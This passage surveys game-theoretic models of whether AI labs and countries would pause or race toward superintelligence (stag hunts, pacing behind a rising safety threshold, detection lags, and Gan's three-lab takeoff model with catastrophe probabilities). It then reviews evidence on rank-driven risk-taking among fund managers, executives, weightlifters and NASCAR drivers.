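People who think an agreement to stop is hopeless often argue that each side should build no matter what the other does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable, because countries could easily break out of it and one that fell months behind might never catch up. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building an AGI and using it are the same act. A country that held back would have no way to retaliate, so Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the probability of catastrophe were well above 50 percent.

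*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which quotes both arguments, replies that the 50 percent figure holds only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, and that the figure falls as the catastrophe gets worse. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing is also a case against it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes both war between great powers and loss of control of AI more likely. They conclude that states face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

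These replies show that a pause can be stable, but they do not fully answer Ash's point about retaliation. A country that learns of its rival's AGI only after a successful deployment can no longer respond usefully, so each side would need to detect the other's preparations before then.

Some heads of AI companies say they would stop if the others did, which is the preference of a player in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. An executive risks little by saying this, so it is weak evidence of what either company would do.

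### When would a leader or a laggard stop?

In the models above, a player cannot reduce the danger once its rival has decided to race. Roussel and colleagues assume that it can, because a country that pauses may still win, and would then win safely. If the leader's advantage in capability is Δ and both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. The larger σ is, the less an advantage counts. A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. The 0.15 is the capability it gains by giving up safety work, and also the probability of catastrophe if it wins.

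Suppose σ is 0.1 and the countries are equally capable. A country that pauses while its rival races still wins 18 percent of the time, so pausing lowers the probability of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. The shared loss therefore still has some effect on the country's choice, and if the catastrophe would be bad enough, the country will pause even if its rival races.

Let C be the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning. Let W be the prize gap on the same scale, and Q the country's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the country prefers to pause when

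C ≥ W·Q·(1 − e^(−B)) / 0.15 − 1.

If the rival races, it prefers to pause when

C ≥ 0.85·W·Q·(e^B − 1) / 0.15 − 1.

The table shows the lowest value of C at which each country pauses in a winner-take-all race with σ at 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Leader, if laggard pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader pauses | Laggard, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
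| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 88% | 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. When the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning, a joint pause requires the harm from a catastrophe to be at least 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the countries are equal. Above 3.6, a joint pause is the only equilibrium, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. With a clear leader, the two sides may therefore not need to trust each other, provided that both consider a catastrophe bad enough.

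More uncertainty and a smaller prize gap both make pausing easier. For equal countries, doubling the uncertainty, σ, lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Cutting the prize gap by 30 percent instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

The model probably makes a pause look too attractive, because even when both countries pause, one of them still wins the full prize. A real moratorium would delay the benefits of superintelligence, perhaps for a long time.

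Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly regard uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. But the thresholds depend on how harmful a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning, so governments that come to see AI as both more dangerous and more valuable may be no closer to stopping.

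### Racing and pacing behind a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms don't make a single decision to deploy but choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any moment. Safety research steadily raises the safety threshold, the level of capability it can handle. A disaster can happen only when the leader is above this threshold, and the risk may grow as the leader gets further above it. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does, until a disaster ends both firms' profits.

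A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firm's position:

- A laggard races until it catches up.
- A leader chooses its best response to a laggard that is racing. It may pause at once when it is above the threshold, or first race further ahead and then pause until its rival or safety research catches up.
- Firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance at the speed of safety research. If they are already a little above it, they pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, waiting would take too long, and they race.

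Suppose the threshold rises at half the full speed of development, and the hazard is the same at any distance above it. Suppose also that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profit at a rate of 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 percent a year.

| Hazard above the threshold | Which strategies are equilibria? |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
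| Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

The lower limit comes from comparing what happens when both firms race with what happens when both pace themselves. If both race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both advance at half speed, profits grow by 5 percent a year and there is no hazard. Pacing therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of more than 5 percent. Below that level, each firm would do better by racing, whatever its rival did.

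Racing in every situation can't be an equilibrium if the hazard is above 10 percent a year. If a leader has just reached the threshold and its rival always races, the leader can slow to half speed and avoid the hazard until the rival catches up. In exchange, it loses half of the 20 percent growth that its own development brings, so slowing down even briefly is worthwhile when the hazard is above 10 percent.

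Between the limits, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slowed down for a rival that never did would be about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had kept racing. The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

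Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms lose less growth by keeping to its speed. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of full speed, the limits in the example would fall to 2 and 4 percent. But even a high hazard doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. If the leader starts far above the threshold, following the pacing strategy may mean racing forever, because it would lose too much growth by waiting for safety research.

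### Why the models disagree

Tan's model makes the catastrophe worse, while Fudenberg and Koh's makes it more likely and counts only the firms' lost profits as its cost. This difference does not explain the disagreement, because a more likely catastrophe has only a modest effect on Tan's players too.

The main difference between the models is whether a player can lower the danger by holding back. Tan gives both players' systems the same safety level, so a player that lets its rival go first is no safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's equations, the hazard depends on the more capable firm, so it falls immediately if the leader slows down but doesn't change if the laggard does. The laggard is thus in much the same position as one of Tan's players, and it races under both strategies.

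The models also differ in whether a rival can respond. Deployment ends Tan's game, so nobody can punish the player that deploys first. In the pacing model, firms can change speed at any time. A firm that stops pacing gets ahead for a while, but its rival may then race for as long as both survive. A firm that has slowed down can also speed up again if its rival does not slow down too.

A pause can work even if it cannot be undone. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can never restart once they stop. The danger comes from developing the technology further, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, neither will go past a certain point. At that point, a firm would no longer want to continue even if its rival had stopped for good, so it can stop knowing that its rival will see this and stop too.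 This suggests that a rival's ability to see and respond matters more than whether a firm can undo a pause.

AI development has so far looked more like a choice of speed than a single deployment, since companies release one model after another and can change their plans between releases. Tan's model would become more relevant if a company or country believed that its next system would decide who wins the race.

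### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

A developer can't respond to progress that it doesn't know about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms whose new models remain hidden for a fixed time before deployment. During this lag, a firm can race while its rival thinks the firm is still pacing. By the time the rival finds out, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close by racing, because both are then moving at full speed.

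In the earlier example, suppose firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year. If the hazard is 6 percent a year, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is about two years or less. At 7 percent the limit is nearly five years, and above 10 percent they can sustain pacing with any lag. A lag of a few months would matter only if the hazard were barely above 5 percent, although it would matter more if profits responded faster to new capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, follow the progress of unreleased models.

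In *Racing to Ruin*, delays in learning that a rival has stopped are also dangerous. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster is certain. A firm that stopped would lose ground until its rival noticed, and the danger would continue in the meantime.

Firms may also doubt that a rival would ever stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm believes the other may be a type that races forever no matter what. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. As trust grows further, two rational firms become less and less likely to race forever.

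Faster detection doesn't always help when trust is limited. Suppose the hazard is 30 percent a year, and each firm thinks there is a one in three chance that its rival is rational. Suppose also that firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, and that full-speed development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20 percent and lowers its rival's at 15 percent. The formulas in *Racing to Ruin* then give these results:

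| Average time to detect that a rival has stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5 years | Both may stop at once, or both may race forever |
| 3 years and 4 months | Both race forever |
| 2 years | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

When detection is slowest, a firm that waited for proof that its rival had stopped would spend years in danger, so it may prefer to stop at an agreed date without proof. Faster detection makes waiting for proof less dangerous, but if each firm waits for the other to go first, neither stops. A firm benefits from stopping first only when detection is faster still, because a rational rival will then follow soon enough.

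## How much of the danger comes from the prize itself?

A lab may race both because it wants the prize and because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. These causes call for different remedies, but most models of an AI race include both, so they can't show how much each matters. Gan separates them by removing one at a time from the same race.

### Three labs in a takeoff

Gan models the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and the first that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Three equal labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Each spends 5 percent on safety, chooses a share for capability research that stays the same for the whole period, and uses the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research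 that produces their successors.

Safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later model. In Gan's baseline, the 5 percent spent on safety halves the hazard about every eight months if capability and the speed of progress are held fixed. A slower lab therefore has more safety knowledge when it reaches each new level of capability.

### When does a lab accept another month of delay?

Suppose three labs compete in an industry worth $600 billion. Unless there is a catastrophe, each lab is sure of $100 billion and has a one in three chance of winning a further $300 billion, so it expects $200 billion. If one lab arrives a month later than its rivals, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points. That costs it $5 billion, or 2.5 percent of what it expects. The delay costs another 0.25 percent because money received later is worth less.

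The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at least 2.75 percent, for example from 25 to 25.7 percent. But only a third of the danger comes from the lab's own project, so a month's delay by one lab removes a third as much of the hazard as the same delay by all three. So the lab slows down only if a month's delay by all three would cut the hazard by at least 8.25 percent.

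In general, a lab accepts one more month of delay if

hazard saved ≥ N·r + k·(N − 1)·p.

The hazard saved is the fall in total hazard over the whole period if every lab took a month longer. The other symbols are:

- N, the number of labs;
- r, the discount rate, which is how much value a payoff loses for each month it is delayed;
- k, how strongly an early arrival wins the prize, measured as the approximate rise in a lab's odds for each month of head start;
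- p, the prize's share of the industry's total value.

In the baseline, N = 3, r = 0.25%, k = 7.5% and p = 0.5. Gan splits the total into three parts.

| Part | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)·r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | k·(N − 1)·p | 7.50 |
| **Total** | | **8.25** |

Gan compares the race with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. Under this rule, no lab can get ahead by hurrying, and the labs together bear all the losses that the model counts. They accept a month of delay whenever it saves at least 0.25 percent, the amount lost to discounting, while a racing lab accepts it only if it saves at least 33 times as much.

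### Taking the causes out one at a time

The table shows what happens when Gan removes each cause.

| | Hazard a month of delay must save | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
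| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The tiny research shares look less strange given the growth in computing power. If a lab's computing power doubles every six months, 0.06 percent of it after 69 months is more than three times what 50 percent was at the start. The long delays therefore depend on labs continuing to add chips at that pace for almost six years. A foreign rival might also catch up long before then. If the common rule must not delay arrival by more than a year, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the catastrophe probability is 47 percent.

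The common rule lowers the catastrophe probability by 69 percentage points. Removing only the contest lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of that reduction. But if Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest lowers it by another 27 points, or 39 percent of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the reduction.

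The order in which the two causes are removed matters because their effects multiply. With the prize in place, a lab that delays by a month loses 2.5 percent of its expected payoff, and the formula triples that loss to 7.5 percent because the lab counts only a third of the hazard. In effect, the hazard externality triples the amount of hazard a delay must remove to be worthwhile, and the contest multiplies it by 11. Removing either cause would slow the labs a great deal, so whichever is removed first appears to account for most of the improvement. The 91 percent figure alone therefore overstates the prize's importance.

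### What if the danger is lower?

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe in the race. That figure is the forecasting group Samotsvety's (2022) estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan treats it as a cautious, low estimate because the danger should be higher if a full-speed race happens.

The common rule now lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 percent to about 4 percent. Removing the contest accounts for 69 percent of this drop if it happens before labs are made to count all their own hazard, and 20 percent if it happens after, for an average of 44 percent. The hazard externality has therefore become the larger cause. Removing the contest alone would lower the probability to about 10 percent, while making labs count all their own hazard would alone lower it to about 8 percent.

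The contest matters less here because of how Gan estimates its strength. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, then works out how strong the contest must be to explain that choice. When the danger is lower, a month of delay reduces the risk by less, so a much weaker contest can explain the same speed. By Gan's formula, a year's head start would multiply a lab's odds of winning by only about 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the baseline. A lab one year ahead of two tied rivals would then win 36 percent of the time, barely more than the 33 percent if all three were level. Such a small advantage is hard to reconcile with a winner-take-all race. If being first is worth a lot and the danger is 25 percent at this speed, labs in the model would race even faster than Gan assumes.

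### How much rests on assumptions

The first row of the results, an 18-month race with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, is an input to the model. Gan took both numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also took the three companies from the group's example, along with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe under strict safety regulation. To work out how productive safety research is, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would also lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

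The model therefore can't show that a race would be this dangerous, or that the prize is this important to real labs. It does show that if labs are willing to race at such a high risk, discounting and the hazard externality can't fully explain why. Together, these two factors would justify refusing a delay only if it saved less than 0.75 percent of hazard a month, but the baseline labs refuse delays that would save almost 8.25 percent.

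Some inputs leave no contest strength that can explain the assumed research share of 50 percent:

- **The catastrophe probability is below about 12 percent.** The hazard externality and discounting alone then push labs beyond 50 percent, so Gan's method gives the prize no role. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although these do not assume a full-speed race.
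- **The race would take less than about 13 months.** The same danger is then packed into fewer months, so slowing down means more exposure to dangerous models for each month of extra safety research. With a nine-month race, a lab whose rivals spend 50 percent on capability research would do better either to slow down almost completely or to go as fast as possible.
- **A year's pause would leave the catastrophe probability above about 49 percent.** Safety research would then be too unproductive for the fit to work.
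- **More than about 79 percent of the danger comes from operating existing models.** A delay then adds too much exposure.

The limit on the length of the race matters in practice because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, according to Gan, and the baseline uses the slowest. The group's forecasts also change quickly. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said they now expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. An earlier start leaves less time to replace these guesses with evidence, though it doesn't necessarily make the race shorter.

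The problem with short races is less serious if the strength of the contest stays at its baseline value rather than being refitted. Labs then spend 95 percent of their computing power on capability research in a 9- or 12-month race and 33 percent in a 36-month race. Removing the contest first still closes about 91 percent of the gap, and the average over the two orders of removal is still about 65 percent.

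The productivity of safety research is harder to estimate because, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of it removes. If safety research were three quarters as productive as in the model's baseline, racing labs would spend 95 percent on capability research and the probability of catastrophe would be 89 percent. At half the baseline productivity, Gan found no equilibrium in which all three labs make the same choice.

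### Changing the number of labs, the prize or the rules

The next table shows how other changes affect the baseline race.

| Change | Share spent on capability research | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Two labs | 11% | 53% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 81% |
| Prize is a quarter of the industry's value | 8% | 49% |
| Every lab spends 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% | 35% at its rivals | 57% |
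| Every lab publishes its findings at once | 0.06% | 6% |

The 95 percent figure is the most a lab can spend after setting aside 5 percent for safety, and it leaves nothing for customers. A real company that did this would lose the revenue that helps pay for its chips. Gan's labs care only about their payoff at the end, so the model is least believable where it predicts the fastest races.

In Gan's model, extra labs speed up the race because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and considers a smaller share of the hazard. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas each of Gan's labs brings its own resources. Gan also assumes that an extra lab adds danger only if it changes how fast the others go. If each lab instead adds danger of its own, the incentive to speed up is strongest with three labs and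 weakens beyond that. Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five Gan tested.

Halving the prize's share of the industry's value lowers the probability of catastrophe by 26 percentage points, and so does making a head start half as useful. Requiring labs to spend 10 percent on safety instead of 5 lowers it by less than 8 points.

When every lab must devote more computing power to safety, the labs offset some of the added protection by going faster. If the minimum is 25 percent, they put all their remaining computing power into capability research. Gan uses this result to argue that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, would not slow the race. The AI Futures Project also suggests a 25 percent minimum for safety, but combines it with a 70 percent minimum for serving customers. That would leave only 5 percent for capability research,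 so Gan's result doesn't apply to the full proposal.

The results are also limited because the model fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety. Gan acknowledges that a lab free to choose would move computing power from customers to safety, since serving customers earns it nothing in the model. The results therefore concern how fast labs develop AI and don't show that competition makes labs neglect safety research.

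If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, it achieves only 27 percent of the rule's reduction in risk. Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own project, because the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 61 percent even if its rivals didn't change pace. The rivals do slow down somewhat, which lowers the probability to 57 percent. The cautious lab arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning drops from one third to about 1 percent.

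Publishing every capability finding immediately has the same effect as the common rule because it removes both causes of the race. No lab can get ahead, and any research moves all the labs forward, so a lab that speeds up the industry also faces the full increase in danger. In practice, a lab could delay publication to gain a head start or keep its best work private. Foreign rivals could also use the findings, a possibility Gan leaves out.

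The labs in Gan's model also can't respond to one another during the race, since each chooses its research share only once. The average hazard in the baseline is 7.7 percent a month, far above the 10 percent a year at which pacing became the only equilibrium in the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh. The comparison is rough because the two models value speed differently, but it suggests that labs facing this much danger might slow down without a common rule if each could see the others' progress and speed up again when another lab sped up.

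## Do people paid by rank take more risk in sport and finance?

A model can show that a competitor would gain from a gamble, but not that real people would take it. Economists have looked for such gambling among fund managers, executives and athletes, whose results are public. Most of their studies measure how widely results vary, such as a fund's returns. Motor racing is closer to the concern about risky AI research, because a driver who takes a chance can cause a crash that involves other cars.

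### Do losing fund managers gamble?

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and typically charges a fixed percentage of that money each year. Investors favour funds that did well the year before. In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) found that new money increased the size of the top 5 percent of American stock funds by nearly 12 percent over the following year. Funds further down the ranking gained much less or lost money. A manager who is behind in June therefore has a reason to take more risk before the year ends.

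Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this idea on 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. They measured risk by volatility, the standard deviation of a fund's returns. Funds that were behind at mid-year raised their volatility more later in the year than funds that were ahead.

*Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) found that this difference disappeared when volatility was estimated from daily returns instead of monthly ones. Half a year contains only six monthly returns. If returns follow a bell curve, a volatility estimate from six returns is typically off by about 30 percent, compared with about 6 percent for 125 daily returns. The monthly estimates were also biased, because a fund's returns are correlated from one day to the next.

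In *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Schwarz (2012) identified a different problem, which he called sorting bias. Suppose all funds normally have a volatility of 15 percent, but in the first half of one year some happen to be at 18 percent and others at 12. If the market rises, the riskier funds will tend to be ahead in June. When every fund returns to 15 percent, the winners seem to have reduced their risk and the losers to have increased it, although no manager responded to the rankings. After correcting for this bias, Schwarz still found that losing managers took more risk in the second half of the year.

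### When losing managers fear for their jobs

A fund manager who gambles and fails may lose their job as well as a bonus. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, argue that managers fear this most when the stock market is falling. Fund companies then close more funds and dismiss more managers, while even the best funds attract little new money.

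They tested this on 18,924 yearly observations of American funds from 1980 to 2003. They used each fund's stock holdings, rather than its returns, to calculate how risky its new portfolio would have been if each stock's volatility had stayed the same. This separates a manager's decisions from unexpected changes in the stocks' volatility.

Kempf and colleagues found that in years when the market was up by June, losing fund managers increased risk more than winning managers. In the seven years when it was down, the losers increased risk less, and the difference in risk change between the best and worst managers was about 10.5 percent of a typical fund's volatility. Across all 24 years, the effect was almost zero because the two patterns cancelled out.

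This could explain why earlier results varied over time. Brown and colleagues found that losers took more risk from 1986 to 1991 but not from 1980 to 1985. The market was down by June in two of the earlier six years and none of the later six. *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry* (Jans and Otten, 2005) found no consistent pattern among 422 British funds between 1989 and 2003, a period that also included both rising and falling markets.

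However, sorting bias could produce the same reversal. Riskier funds tend to lead in a rising market and trail in a falling one, so if each fund's risk then returned to its usual level, losers would seem to add risk in good years and cut it in bad ones. Measuring risk from funds' holdings excludes changes in the stocks' own volatility, but some managers may have held unusually risky stocks in the spring and planned to sell them regardless of rank. Fear of dismissal is a plausible explanation, but the reversal alone doesn't prove it.

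Managers also compete with colleagues at the same company, for example for promotion. In *Tournaments in Mutual-Fund Families*, Kempf and Ruenzi (2008) found that managers adjust their risk according to their rank within the company, and that the direction of the adjustment depends on how much competition they face there. In an earlier version, Kempf and Ruenzi (2004) reported that managers at companies with few funds behave in the opposite way to those at companies with many. One possible reason is that a manager with few rivals can anticipate how each will respond.

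### Do leaders play safe?

Chen and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to leading funds. In their model, a leader with one rival always plays safe, as in the earlier bell-curve example. With two or more rivals, it should play safe only if its lead is large enough, because there is more chance that one of them will get lucky.

Suppose a leader faces two tied rivals, each with a spread of 1. The leader can either take no risk or choose the same spread.

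| Size of lead | Chance of winning if the leader avoids risk | Chance if the leader gambles too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34% | 39% |
| 1 | 71% | 63% |

The leader does better by gambling until its lead reaches about 0.5, so a narrow lead over several rivals may not make a competitor cautious.

Chen and colleagues then examined the daily returns of American funds from 1999 to 2022, a sample of 58,419 yearly observations. Funds generally became less volatile in the second half of the year. The table shows the average change outside the 2008 financial crisis.

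| Position at the end of June | Change in volatility |
|---|---|
| Top fifth | −2.40 percentage points |
| Middle three fifths | −1.98 percentage points |
| Bottom fifth | −2.32 percentage points |

Leaders therefore reduced their volatility by 0.42 points more than funds in the middle, a small change compared with the average fund's volatility of 20 percent. The trailing funds also became more cautious, which the model doesn't predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that the trailing funds' managers may have feared dismissal.

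Funds with bigger leads cut their risk more. The median fund in the leading group was 1.5 percentage points above the cut-off for the top fifth, while a fund at the 95th percentile was 3.4 points above it. Chen and colleagues estimate that the 95th-percentile fund would reduce its volatility by about 1.1 points more than the median fund.

Funds returning to their normal level of risk could also explain part of this. Funds that take unusually high risks in the first half of the year are more likely to finish that half near the top or bottom, so both groups would later seem to become more cautious. But this doesn't easily explain why the size of the gap matters more for leaders than for trailing funds. It also doesn't explain why leaders cut risk more as December approaches, while the trailing funds' extra caution fades. These differences are better evidence than the averages in the table that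 leaders protect their position.

Even the finding about leaders is disputed. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* reports that managers far ahead of their peers and managers far behind are both more likely to increase risk than those in the middle. Managers far ahead are less likely to lose their jobs, so they may feel freer to take risks.

### Executives competing for a bigger job

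The gap between a chief executive's pay and that of the managers just below works like the prize in a promotion tournament. *Tournament incentives, firm risk, and corporate policies* (Kini and Williams, 2012) found that companies with larger gaps were riskier. These companies also borrowed more, concentrated on fewer businesses and spent more on research and development, but spent less on buildings and equipment. This is consistent with executives taking risks to win promotion, but it could also mean that risky companies need to pay their chief executives more.

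Other studies look at chief executives whose pay depends on how their company performs relative to its peers. *Rocking the Boat* finds that companies take more risk when their chief executive is behind partway through such a contest than when the chief executive is ahead. The difference is larger near the deadline and when winning matters more to the chief executive. *Relative versus Absolute Performance Evaluation and CEO Decision-Making* finds that companies' investment, financing and operating policies move further from industry norms after a switch to this kind of pay, and closer to them after a switch to absolute targets. A company might change its pay scheme because it already plans to change its strategy, so the switch may not be the cause of these policy changes.

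Chief executives can also compete for better-paid jobs at other companies. Researchers measure this prize by comparing a chief executive's pay with the highest in the industry. The evidence on whether a larger prize encourages risk is conflicting. *The CEO's industry tournament and crash risk reduction* associates a larger prize with a lower risk that the company's share price will crash. Lonare, Nart and Tuncez (2021), in *Industry Tournament Incentives and Corporate Hedging Policies*, describe these incentives as encouraging risk and making crashes more likely. They also find that companies whose chief executives face larger prizes hedge more, meaning they use financial contracts to limit losses from events such as currency movements. Executives may be hedging risks that can't help them win a better-paid job while still taking risks that can.

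Competition for promotion can also encourage people to break rules. Gad, Nguyen and Scapin (2022) cite earlier evidence that it leads to misreported results and less cooperation between colleagues, and that it is associated with more aggressive tax reporting. This behaviour is more like skipping a safety test than betting on an untried design, because it makes a competitor look better immediately and creates a danger that may appear later.

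### Weightlifters just behind the leaders

A fund's volatility reflects both its manager's choices and events in the market. In weightlifting, researchers can see how much risk an athlete intended to take, because athletes announce each weight before trying to lift it. A heavier lift earns a higher score if it succeeds but is more likely to fail.

In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Each lifter has six attempts, and the rankings change after every round, so they could compare one lifter's choices at different ranks in the same competition, after adjusting for the lifter's previous attempt. The table shows how much more weight lifters announced at lower ranks than in first place.

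| Current rank | Extra weight |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.4 kg |
| 3rd | 0.5 kg |
| 4th | 0.7 kg |
| 6th | 0.9 kg |
| 10th | 0.8 kg |
| 13th | 0.6 kg |

Below 17th place, athletes took no more risk than when they were leading. The jump in risk between third and fourth place is consistent with the prizes, since only the top three win medals. An athlete in fourth place has little to lose and could still win a medal, while one in 20th place would probably miss the medals even if a gamble succeeded.

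These estimates may be too low, because earlier attempts affect both an athlete's rank and the next announcement. When Genakos and Pagliero corrected for this, they found that athletes announced at least 1.8 kg more when they were in sixth place than when they were in first. That is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next.

Athletes were also less likely to succeed when ranked near the top. An athlete was at least 10 percent more likely to lift a given weight when ranked sixth than when ranked first. Athletes also failed more often in prestigious or closely fought competitions. Genakos and Pagliero suggest that athletes perform worse under pressure. Competitors may therefore fail more often when the stakes are high, even if they haven't chosen to take more risk.

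In biathlon, which combines skiing and rifle shooting, competitors also take more risk when they face more rivals or closer ones, according to *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022). The study, which used competition results and a survey of athletes, considered actions that improve performance immediately but may lead to a large loss. For example, a biathlete who shoots quickly saves a few seconds but may miss and lose much more time.

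Not every sport shows such effects. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* looks at professional teams that meet twice and finds no support for the predictions that the team behind after the first stage will gamble in the second, or that the leading team will try harder or sabotage its rival.

### Crashes in motor racing

A racing driver who takes risks can endanger others. In *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, Becker and Huselid (1992) studied 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the main American stock car series. They measured the prize gap as the difference between the average winnings of the top 20 drivers and those of the other drivers. They measured danger by counting caution laps, which drivers complete slowly and without overtaking while crews clear the track after an accident.

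Across all 28 races, the prize gap had almost no relationship with the number of caution laps. But when the gap was above about $14,200, one standard deviation above average, each additional $1,000 went with about 4.5 more caution laps, an increase of more than 10 percent. When the gap was smaller than that, each additional $1,000 went with about 5.5 fewer.

This is weak evidence that very large prizes cause accidents. The result for very large gaps depends on at most three races, since only three had a prize gap above $13,000. Those races may have differed in other ways, such as track layout. Becker and Huselid left out the Daytona race because its prizes and prestige were exceptional, and the relationship became considerably weaker when they included it. They warn readers to interpret the safety results "very cautiously".

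The effect on performance is clearer than the effect on safety. Drivers' results improved as the prize gap rose towards its average of $11,400, but larger gaps brought almost no further improvement. If the safety result is also right, the largest gaps caused more accidents while barely improving results. Race organisers may not mind, because, as Becker and Huselid point out, the excitement of accidents attracts fans.

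In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) found that drivers had more crashes when more lower-ranked drivers were close enough to overtake them in the standings. This suggests that people take risks to defend a position as well as to improve it.

NASCAR later introduced a playoff in which the top drivers compete for the championship while lower-ranked drivers take part in the same races. In *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski (2012) found more accidents in playoff races. In the races leading up to the playoff, a driver's rank relative to the leader predicted accidents better than the number of points between them. Pressure could explain some of these accidents, as it may explain the failed lifts of leading weightlifters.

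### How similar are AI developers?

The weightlifting results suggest that an AI company close behind the leader is more likely to gamble than one years behind. The racing results suggest that a leader may also take risks if several rivals are about to catch up. A company far behind might gamble, but the fund studies suggest that it has a reason to hold back if its managers would lose their jobs after a failure.

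The measured effects are mostly small. Leading funds changed their volatility by about 2 percent of its average level, and weightlifters added a kilogram or two. None of these competitors behaved like the players in Seel and Strack's casino model, where most players in a group of ten end up with almost nothing. Real competitors care about more than first place, and most would like to compete again.

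AI developers might respond more strongly because the prize could be much larger and they may not expect a second chance. But changing course is harder for them. A fund manager can add risk in minutes by buying futures contracts, while an AI company may need months and a lot of computing power to try a new design.

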